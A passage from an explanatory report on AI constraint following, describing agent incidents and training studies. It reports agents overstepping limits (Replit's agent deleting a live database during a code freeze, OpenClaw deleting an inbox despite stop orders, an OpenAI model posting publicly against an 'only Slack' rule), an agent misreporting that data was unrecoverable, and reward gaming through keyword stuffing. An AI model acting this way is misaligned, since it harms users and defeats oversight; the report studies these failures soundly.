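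"Clearly received" means only that the instruction appears in the log. The model may still have misinterpreted it, or it may no longer have been in the model's context window, because a log can keep a message that the agent's software has already removed from the text it sends to the model. Loss of context may therefore account for more than the 4.3% of all episodes attributed to it.

### A deleted database

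Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, spent several days in July 2025 building software with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from a user's descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his claim that the agent deleted a live database despite his instructions not to change any code without permission. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit*, Lemkin had given the instruction repeatedly.

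The only explanation on record is the agent's own. SFist (2025) describes screenshots, published by Lemkin, in which the agent wrote that it "panicked" and disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". This is poor evidence of what happened inside the model, because the agent produced the explanation after the event. Tom's Hardware also reports that Lemkin had asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" A model can generate a confession from such a question without any record of why it acted.

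The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that also reverses database changes, and Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried it and got his data back.

Lemkin repeated the instruction, so the agent is less likely to have lost track of it. The agent may have pursued its task despite the freeze, or it may have interpreted the ban on code changes as not covering the database. Choosing between these explanations would require the full log, including the text the model received just before the deletion.

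### An emptied inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message, which Willison (2026) reproduces, ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails. A screenshot shows her writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes while the agent continued. She stopped it by shutting down its processes on the computer. Goldman (2026) reports that it had deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it had deleted a large part of it.

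According to Yue, the inbox was so large that the software began summarising earlier text (compaction), and the summary left out her instruction. This fits the fact that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which would have been less likely to fill the context window. Of the incidents described here, this one has the best evidence that the instruction was lost, although Yue did not publish the summary.

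Compaction doesn't easily explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, because those messages were new. The software may not have passed them on while the model was working through a series of commands, or the model may have received them and continued anyway.

IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later wrote "I violated it". The agent may still have had the instruction, or it could have inferred the rule from Yue, who had just complained that it was deleting her emails without her approval.

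### Slack or GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the third incident, which occurred during an internal test of a model that was built to work alone for long periods and was not publicly available. The model's task came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model submitted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where the contest's instructions tell participants to submit results.

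The record fits a conflict between instructions better than a lost instruction or a simple misunderstanding. The model had two instructions about where to post and followed the one from the contest, although the word "only" in the other instruction ruled that out. OpenAI presents the incident as an example of persistence, because the model kept pursuing a goal through repeated attempts. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission, so they may have chosen the same instruction but failed to carry it out.

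OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, but it doesn't say that this caused the GitHub post. Kruthof's method of questioning a copy of the conversation could help test whether it did.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

### Why reports give no rate

A single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that agents never act against a plain instruction. It can't show how often they do, because the number of published cases depends on more than the violation rate:

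*reports = tasks × violation rate × share of violations that someone publishes*

The number of published reports doesn't show how often agents violate constraints. Ten reports from 100,000 tasks could mean that agents violated a constraint in 1% of tasks and users published 1% of the violations, or that agents violated one in only 0.1% of tasks and users published 10%. Severity also affects what gets reported, since a deleted database is far more likely to reach the news than a list with six items instead of five. A single incident can also produce several reports. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists five reports of the Replit deletion under one incident.

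*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents. A language model found 6,623 descriptions of agents departing from what users expected, of which 863 (13.0%) concerned a violated instruction. The only more common failure, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. In a check against human labels, the model was usually right when it identified a failure but missed about a third of the failures that people found.

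The 13.0% and Tang and colleagues' 38.3% are hard to compare because they are based on different kinds of complaint and different lists of categories. In the session logs, constraint violations made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, although there were fewer complaints per message. On Reddit, the share of reports about agents not adhering to instructions or plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% between January 2025 and June 2026. These opposite trends can both be true, since a share also changes when users start or stop complaining about other things.

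Mittal and colleagues then tested whether the number of reports reflects what users experience. They asked 73 frequent users of agents to recall a failure, then showed them descriptions of failures from the Reddit categories. Only about half could recall a specific failure unaided. Across the 23 categories, the ranking by number of Reddit reports had almost no correlation (0.03) with the ranking by share of participants who had experienced the failure. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

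Only 14 to 17 people rated each category in the survey, and nearly half of the participants worked in software engineering. Participants reported whether they had ever experienced a failure, so the results don't distinguish someone who had seen one ignored instruction in a thousand tasks from someone who saw one every day.

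## Studies of how training shapes constraint following

User complaints can't show whether training improves constraint following, because developers switch models and change how they use them at the same time. Benchmark rankings also reflect several differences at once. In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.5 did far better than Llama 3.1 405B, but the two models differ in age, training text and probably every later stage of training, so their scores can't show which difference mattered.

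Better evidence comes from comparing a model before and after one change in its training. Outside researchers usually can't retrain commercial models, so most of these experiments use open models, many with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results show what a type of training can do, but not how much it contributed to a commercial model's score.

### Predicting text and imitating answers

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Some of that text contains instructions followed by answers that obey them, so the model gets a little practice, but nothing in this stage checks whether an answer meets a constraint. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example from OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece,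 it produced three more story assignments. This ignores the request, but it is a plausible continuation because a web page could contain such a list.

Instruction tuning uses requests paired with good answers, but the model still learns by predicting tokens. Training minimises

*loss = −Σ log P(next token of the example answer, given the request and the tokens before it)*

Suppose a request sets a limit of 50 words and the example answer has 45. Training makes that answer more probable, including its stopping point. From many such examples, the model can learn to base the length of its answer on the number in the request. However, the loss gives the same weight to tokens that matter to the constraint as to any others, and training doesn't include a word count of answers the model writes itself. If an example answer exceeds the limit in the request, the model learns to exceed it too.

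Two early projects got their training examples from different sources. FLAN (Wei and colleagues, 2021) added written instructions to existing language-processing tasks. For InstructGPT, a retrained version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to requests. Some of the requests came from users of OpenAI's models, and the contractors wrote others themselves.

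Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million FLAN examples, so the two approaches can be compared on the same starting model. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN version's 78% of the time. The FLAN version also did worse than a GPT-3 trained only on contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that FLAN's tasks were too different from what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, whereas open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Training on one-word answers such as "positive" also gives a model little practice with limits on length or tone.

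Ouyang and colleagues had raters mark whether each answer satisfied the constraint in its request, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." InstructGPT models satisfied the constraint more often than GPT-3. Both started from the same model, so the gain comes from the later training. But the mark was a single yes or no, which doesn't distinguish an answer that missed one constraint from one that missed several. The researchers also observed that InstructGPT still got worse when a request had several constraints, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

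### When raters prefer the violation

The yes-or-no mark was part of the testing, and the model never received it as a reward. InstructGPT's reward came from rankings. Raters put between four and nine answers to the same request in order, and a second model, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score *r* such that

*probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = σ(r₁ − r₂)*

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Rana's curve. The language model then wrote new answers, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. A missed constraint therefore costs the model something only if it tends to lower an answer's rank.

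Suppose a user asks for an explanation of dividends in at most 50 words. Answer A has 45 words, and raters would give it 6 out of 10 for quality. Answer B has 120 words and a useful example, and would get 8 for quality. If the raters also value compliance, their overall judgment might be

*reward = quality + w × compliance*

where compliance is 1 if the answer keeps to the limit and 0 if it doesn't.

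| Weight on compliance, *w* | Reward for A | Reward for B | Chance that raters prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 88% |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 73% |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 27% |

With a weight of 1, the raters care about the limit, but training still pushes the model towards the answer that breaks it. The weight on compliance has to exceed the difference in quality, which is 2 here. A bigger difference would require a bigger weight, so no fixed weight ensures compliance in every case.

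Raters may also fail to notice a violation, since few people count the words in a 60-word answer. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and usually only one person labelled each comparison. A model can also pick up general habits from raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged simple answers too much partly because they had told raters to reward humility. A model's default habits can therefore come from preference training as well as from the text it was first trained on.

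### Training against excess length

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tests a remedy for the problem in the example. Its training data began as 3,200 pairs of answers that people had ranked, without length limits. According to the paper, people preferred the longer answer in 1,894 pairs and the shorter one in 1,083. The method left out the other 223 pairs, in which the answers differed in length by fewer than ten words.

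The method makes two new training examples from each remaining pair by adding a length limit to the request. Both answers fit within one limit, so the original preference stands. The other limit falls between the two lengths, so the longer answer automatically loses. For the dividend explanations, B would still win under a limit of 130 words, but A would win under a limit of 80. Because the two answers stay the same, the model has to learn that the better one depends on the limit.

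The researchers trained several models on the original pairs alone and on the original and new pairs together. They used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the answers exceeded the limit on 802 test requests:

| Starting model | Before this training | Original pairs | With length limits added |
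|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, no instruction tuning | 62.6% | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 28.2% | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, no instruction tuning | 71.6% | 58.1% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.0% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

The added limits made a large difference in three of the four models. Ordinary preference training did not clearly increase violations in any of them, and it reduced violations in two. These results suggest more strongly that ordinary preference training fails to teach models to follow length limits than that it teaches models to break them.

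Penalising length during the training of Llama 2 70B was a poor substitute for training with stated limits, reducing the violation rate only to 45.0%. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth of their original size, the model trained on the original pairs violated them close to 100% of the time. The model trained with limits stayed below 10%, showing that it had learned to respond to the number rather than just to write less.

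The training covered only maximum lengths, stated in one fixed wording. On ordinary requests without length limits, answer quality stayed about the same overall, though Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rate against a reference model fell from 25.8% to 22.7%.

*LARFT* (2026) starts from the idea that models are poor at judging length. It combines rewards for meeting a length constraint with a second exercise in which the model identifies the length of an answer it has just written. Across four starting models, scores rose by an average of 20.92 points on three length benchmarks and fell by 1.45 on four tests of general ability.

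### Rewards from a program

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards penalises a missed constraint directly. The model writes several answers to a request, a program checks each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Unlike in instruction tuning, the model learns from its own finished answers.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on IFEval's 25 types of constraint and 29 new ones. They attached up to six constraints to each request and rewarded the models for each one they met. They then used IFEval to test the models on constraint types included in training, and IFBench to test them on types that were not.

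Their main model was Tülu 3 8B, which had already gone through instruction tuning and preference training. They also measured the quality of its answers to general requests with AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares them with another model's answers.

| Training of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval, practised types | IFBench, new types | AlpacaEval 2, answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
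| With the program's reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| With the program's reward and a quality score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training with the program's reward improved both benchmark scores. The gain on new types suggests that the model learned something more general than 54 separate tricks, but the gain was uneven. Scores on IFBench's word constraints rose from 7.0 to 48.1, while scores on its counting constraints rose only from 45.3 to 53.1. Pyatkin and colleagues designed the 29 training types to cover skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying, so IFBench's constraints are new but somewhat related to the training types.

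Training on constraints with one range of numbers transferred only partly to another range. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a range separate from the test's did consistently worse on IFEval than models trained on the same range as the test. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's values did as well as the same-range models or better. Leaving all length or keyword constraints out of training lowered the IFEval score more than leaving out constraints on capital letters or format.

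Pyatkin and colleagues compared this method with preference training, using the same requests and checkers for both. Preference training needs pairs of answers, one that meets every constraint and one that doesn't. These pairs were hard to collect because the five models that supplied the answers met every constraint only 6 to 26% of the time.

Preference training brought the version of Tülu with both earlier stages to 79.67 on IFEval and 29.3 on IFBench. Training with the program's reward brought the same version to 89.65 and 30.6. The program's reward therefore had a large advantage on constraint types practised in training but only a small one on new types. The final model in the table scored much higher on IFBench, probably in large part because it was trained on a wider set of constraints.

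### The price in answer quality

A reward that checks only the constraints gives the same score to A, the 45-word explanation of dividends, and to an answer that repeats the word "dividend" 45 times. Pyatkin and colleagues found this failure in practice. In one example, the model had to find the price at which a flower shop would make the most profit, in an answer of at least 972 words that included several keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model filled its answer with repeated keywords in bold and never solved the problem. A test of compliance alone would have missed this failure, and would also have missed the failure of one of the training methods that Yoon and colleagues tried on negated questions.

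The fall in the AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3 suggests a wider loss of quality. Only three of that test's 805 requests state a length limit, according to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, so awkward constraints in the test are unlikely to explain the fall. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge fell much less, with GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, going from 84.3 to 83.2.

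Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the IFEval and IFBench requests without seeing the constraints, and it rated the starting model's answers higher than the trained model's. This is weaker evidence of damage, because a good answer to a constrained request can look odd to a judge that doesn't know about the constraint. For example, a summary in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet won't be the best summary by ordinary standards.

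Their remedy adds a quality score from a reward model, but not in the same way as the formula in the dividend example. If *V* is the program's reward and *S* the quality score, the final reward is

- *V + 1* if *V* is above 0 and *S* is above 7
- *V − 0.5* if *V* is above 0 and *S* is 7 or less
- *V* if *V* is 0 or less

When one constraint is worth 1 point, a good answer that follows it scores 2 and a bad answer that follows it scores 0.5. An answer that breaks the constraint scores 0 however good it is, so it can no longer beat a compliant answer on quality.

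The protection is weaker when there are two constraints worth 1 point each. A good answer that meets one of them scores 2 points, and a poor answer that meets both scores 1.5. The model could again score higher by dropping a constraint and writing well.

In the experiment, the combined reward restored most of the lost quality but eliminated most of the gain on new constraints. The model scored 30 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 when trained with the program's reward alone and 25.5 before this training. Pyatkin and colleagues call the combined model's instruction following "slightly lower", which describes its IFEval result better than its IFBench result. The training runs also differed in length and settings, so the quality score may not explain the whole difference.

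### Rewards for semantic constraints

A program can't check whether a text sounds polite, so some researchers add a judge model to the reward. In *VerIF* (2025), code checks length, format and keywords, and a language model checks everything else. The code returns one yes-or-no result for all its constraints together, and the language model returns another for the rest.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RECAST*, give credit for each constraint separately. Their reward is the share of constraints that the answer meets:

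*reward = constraints met ÷ constraints in the request*

When the reward is the fraction of constraints met, an answer that meets eight out of ten gets 0.8. This helps with difficult requests, where an all-or-nothing reward would be 0 for every answer the model tried, and training could not favour the better ones. But missing one constraint out of ten lowers the reward by only 0.1, even if it is the one the user cares about most.

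Guo and colleagues built 30,000 training examples with 19 types of constraint. They started from an existing set of requests and answers, found constraints that the answers already satisfied, and added suitable ones to the requests. Several models then wrote new answers, and a vote among models selected the best.

They first used these examples for instruction tuning and then applied the reward. As a comparison, they tuned the same two starting models on the original set. The table gives the all-constraints rate at four levels of difficulty, with more constraints at each level:

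| Starting model and training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on the original set | 19.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on *RECAST* | 18.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on *RECAST*, then rewarded | 17.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned on the original set | 19.5% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned on *RECAST* | 14.5% | 13.0% | 6.5% | 4.5% |
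| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned on *RECAST*, then rewarded | 16.5% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 7.0% |

Training on new examples with many constraints improved models' performance on requests with many constraints, but even the best models failed more than 90% of the hardest requests. On the easiest requests, models trained on the new examples did slightly worse than those trained on the original set.

Guo and colleagues report that the reward improved performance at every level, but the share of requests for which the model met all constraints fell at one level for Llama and at two for Qwen. These rates come in steps of half a point, so each level probably has 200 requests, and a two-point change would mean a difference of only four requests. The claim rests mainly on an average that combines these rates with separate rates for program-checkable and semantic constraints. That average rose by 1.4 points for Llama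 and 1.1 for Qwen.

The evidence for the reward is stronger on other tests. On FollowBench, the reward raised the share of requests with every constraint met from 57.1% to 61.8% for Llama and from 59.6% to 63.2% for Qwen. It also made up for a small loss of general ability. Qwen's average score on two tests of knowledge and reasoning was 37.6% after tuning on the original set, 35.0% after tuning on the new examples, and 38.4% after training with the reward.

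The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama also did better on the *RECAST* test than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training, because the larger model learned from different data and was not trained on this kind of request.

When a judge's verdicts are used as the reward, the model is also trained on the judge's errors. In tests by Su and colleagues, GPT-4.1 as an ordinary judge passed most of the answers that violated the request. A model trained with such a judge would often receive full reward for a violation. Su and colleagues instead used their own checker to show the model an explanation of what it had got wrong, which improved compliance without further training.

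### Copying the constraint into the answer

Training can also reward answers that comply only on the surface. Sharma and colleagues point out this weakness in the common method of taking constraints from existing texts. One of their constraints, from an article about a protest, was "Include details about students chanting slogans and marching to the state Capitol". A model can satisfy it by pasting nearly the same sentence into its answer.

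Their summary test suggests that such shortcuts are common. Llama 3 8B's articles met 50.7% of the constraints that came from a single news article, but summaries of those articles met only 15.2%. Part of the drop is harmless, as with GPT-5 Mini.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how closely each constraint matched the most similar sentence in the answer, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. For GPT-5 Mini, the average was 0.589 with constraints from one article, and using more general constraints that two articles shared reduced it only slightly, to 0.546.

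Sharma and colleagues suggest that training models to satisfy specific constraints encourages copying and may explain why models so often comply superficially. The conjecture is reasonable and would apply to *RECAST*, whose constraints also come from existing answers. But they compared finished models and different sets of constraints, not models before and after training. Testing the conjecture would require training one copy of a model on specific constraints and another on general ones, then comparing the summaries of their answers.

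Training on general constraints also has a drawback, because models already satisfy many of them by default. If every answer in a group meets a constraint, that constraint adds the same amount to every reward, and the model learns nothing from it. To make a better test, Sharma and colleagues replaced such constraints with harder ones, which lowered GPT-5 Mini's compliance from 95.1% to 78.2%. The harder constraints would probably be more useful for training too.

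### Reasoning and constraint following

Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and several experiments from 2025 found that this made them worse at following constraints. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, gave models the same requests with and without an instruction to reason step by step. On IFEval, the share of constraints met fell in 13 of 14 models:

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
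|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% |

Li and colleagues read the answers and found that reasoning helped with some constraints, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model concentrated on the content and exceeded a word limit, or added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. Models also attended less to the words of the constraint when they wrote an answer after reasoning. This may explain some of the failures, but it doesn't establish the cause.

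The experiment changed the prompt rather than the training, so the study's closest evidence on the effect of training is its comparison of DeepSeek V3 with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 met 83.3% of IFEval's constraints and V3 met 85.2%, and they scored almost the same on a benchmark with more complex requests. Li and colleagues caution that such pairs are not fully controlled, because a reasoning model may also have had other training. The two-point difference is also small compared with Llama 3 8B's 16-point drop.

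In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematical problems with added constraints. They found that models often followed instructions less well after training on long examples of reasoning or after reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. The problem was worse when the models wrote more. Simple interventions restored some of the lost compliance but made the models worse at mathematics.

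This result makes sense because such training usually relies on a program that checks only the final number. A solution with the right number earns the full reward even if it ignores an instruction to answer in French. Compliance can fall without the training rewarding disobedience, because nothing maintains compliance while the rest of the model's answers change.

*ReasonIF* (2025) tested constraints on the reasoning itself, such as its language, format or length. Even the best open model followed them less than 25% of the time, and compliance fell as problems got harder. Most users care more about the answer than the reasoning, so this failure is less serious than the low rate suggests, but it matters if someone needs to read or limit the reasoning.

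In 2026 experiments with newer models, switching on reasoning greatly improved Qwen3.5 27B's results on Xu and colleagues' program-checked tasks and made GPT-OSS-20B much better at avoiding forbidden words in the game of Taboo. These results contradict a general claim that reasoning harms constraint following. They don't refute Fu and colleagues, because a model trained to reason before answering may do unusually badly when it has to answer without reasoning. The right comparison would be a model that never had the reasoning training.

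What the training rewards probably matters more than whether the model reasons. Pyatkin and colleagues used their program's reward to train a version of Qwen 2.5 7B without instruction tuning, with a prompt that encouraged reasoning. It scored 53.7 on IFBench, compared with 45.9 for the instruction-tuned version after the same kind of training. Reasoning and a reward for constraints can therefore work well together, although the two versions also had different starting points. The higher-scoring model was a poor general assistant, scoring only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2.

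### Ranking instructions by source

A model may receive general rules from the company that trained it, a system prompt from a developer who builds a service with it, and a request from the user. Some companies train their models to rank these sources, usually in that order, and to follow the higher-ranked one if two instructions conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues call this an "instruction hierarchy", after a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues, and add that a similar ranking could apply to the parts of a single request.

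Training a model to put the system prompt above the user's request requires examples in which the two deliberately conflict. Suppose a bank's system prompt tells the model to recommend only the bank's own funds, and a user asks for five US shares that are dividend-oriented rather than growth-oriented. The training would favour an answer that recommends the bank's funds over one that lists five shares, so it would penalise the model for meeting the user's constraint.

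The answer still violates the request, but the violation is intended. This differs from the failures in most benchmarks, where every constraint comes from the same source and nothing outranks it. An evaluator who sees only the user's message could mistake the effect of the ranking for a failure to understand "shares".

Under the ranking, a model may ignore only the part of a request that conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. If the bank offers both a dividend fund and a growth fund, the model can respect the system prompt and still recommend the dividend fund. Recommending the growth fund would be an ordinary violation. Training could also make a model give less weight to users' constraints even when no other instruction conflicts with them. Sending the same request with and without the system prompt would help distinguish these cases, but users of a finished service usually can't remove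 the system prompt or even read it. Unless the model mentions the restriction, they can't tell why they didn't get what they asked for.

Ranking instructions by their source can also protect a user's constraint. Web pages and documents that an agent reads during a task would normally rank below the person who assigned it. In OpenAI's internal test, a model that reliably applied such a ranking would have kept its results on Slack, regardless of the contest's instructions to participants.
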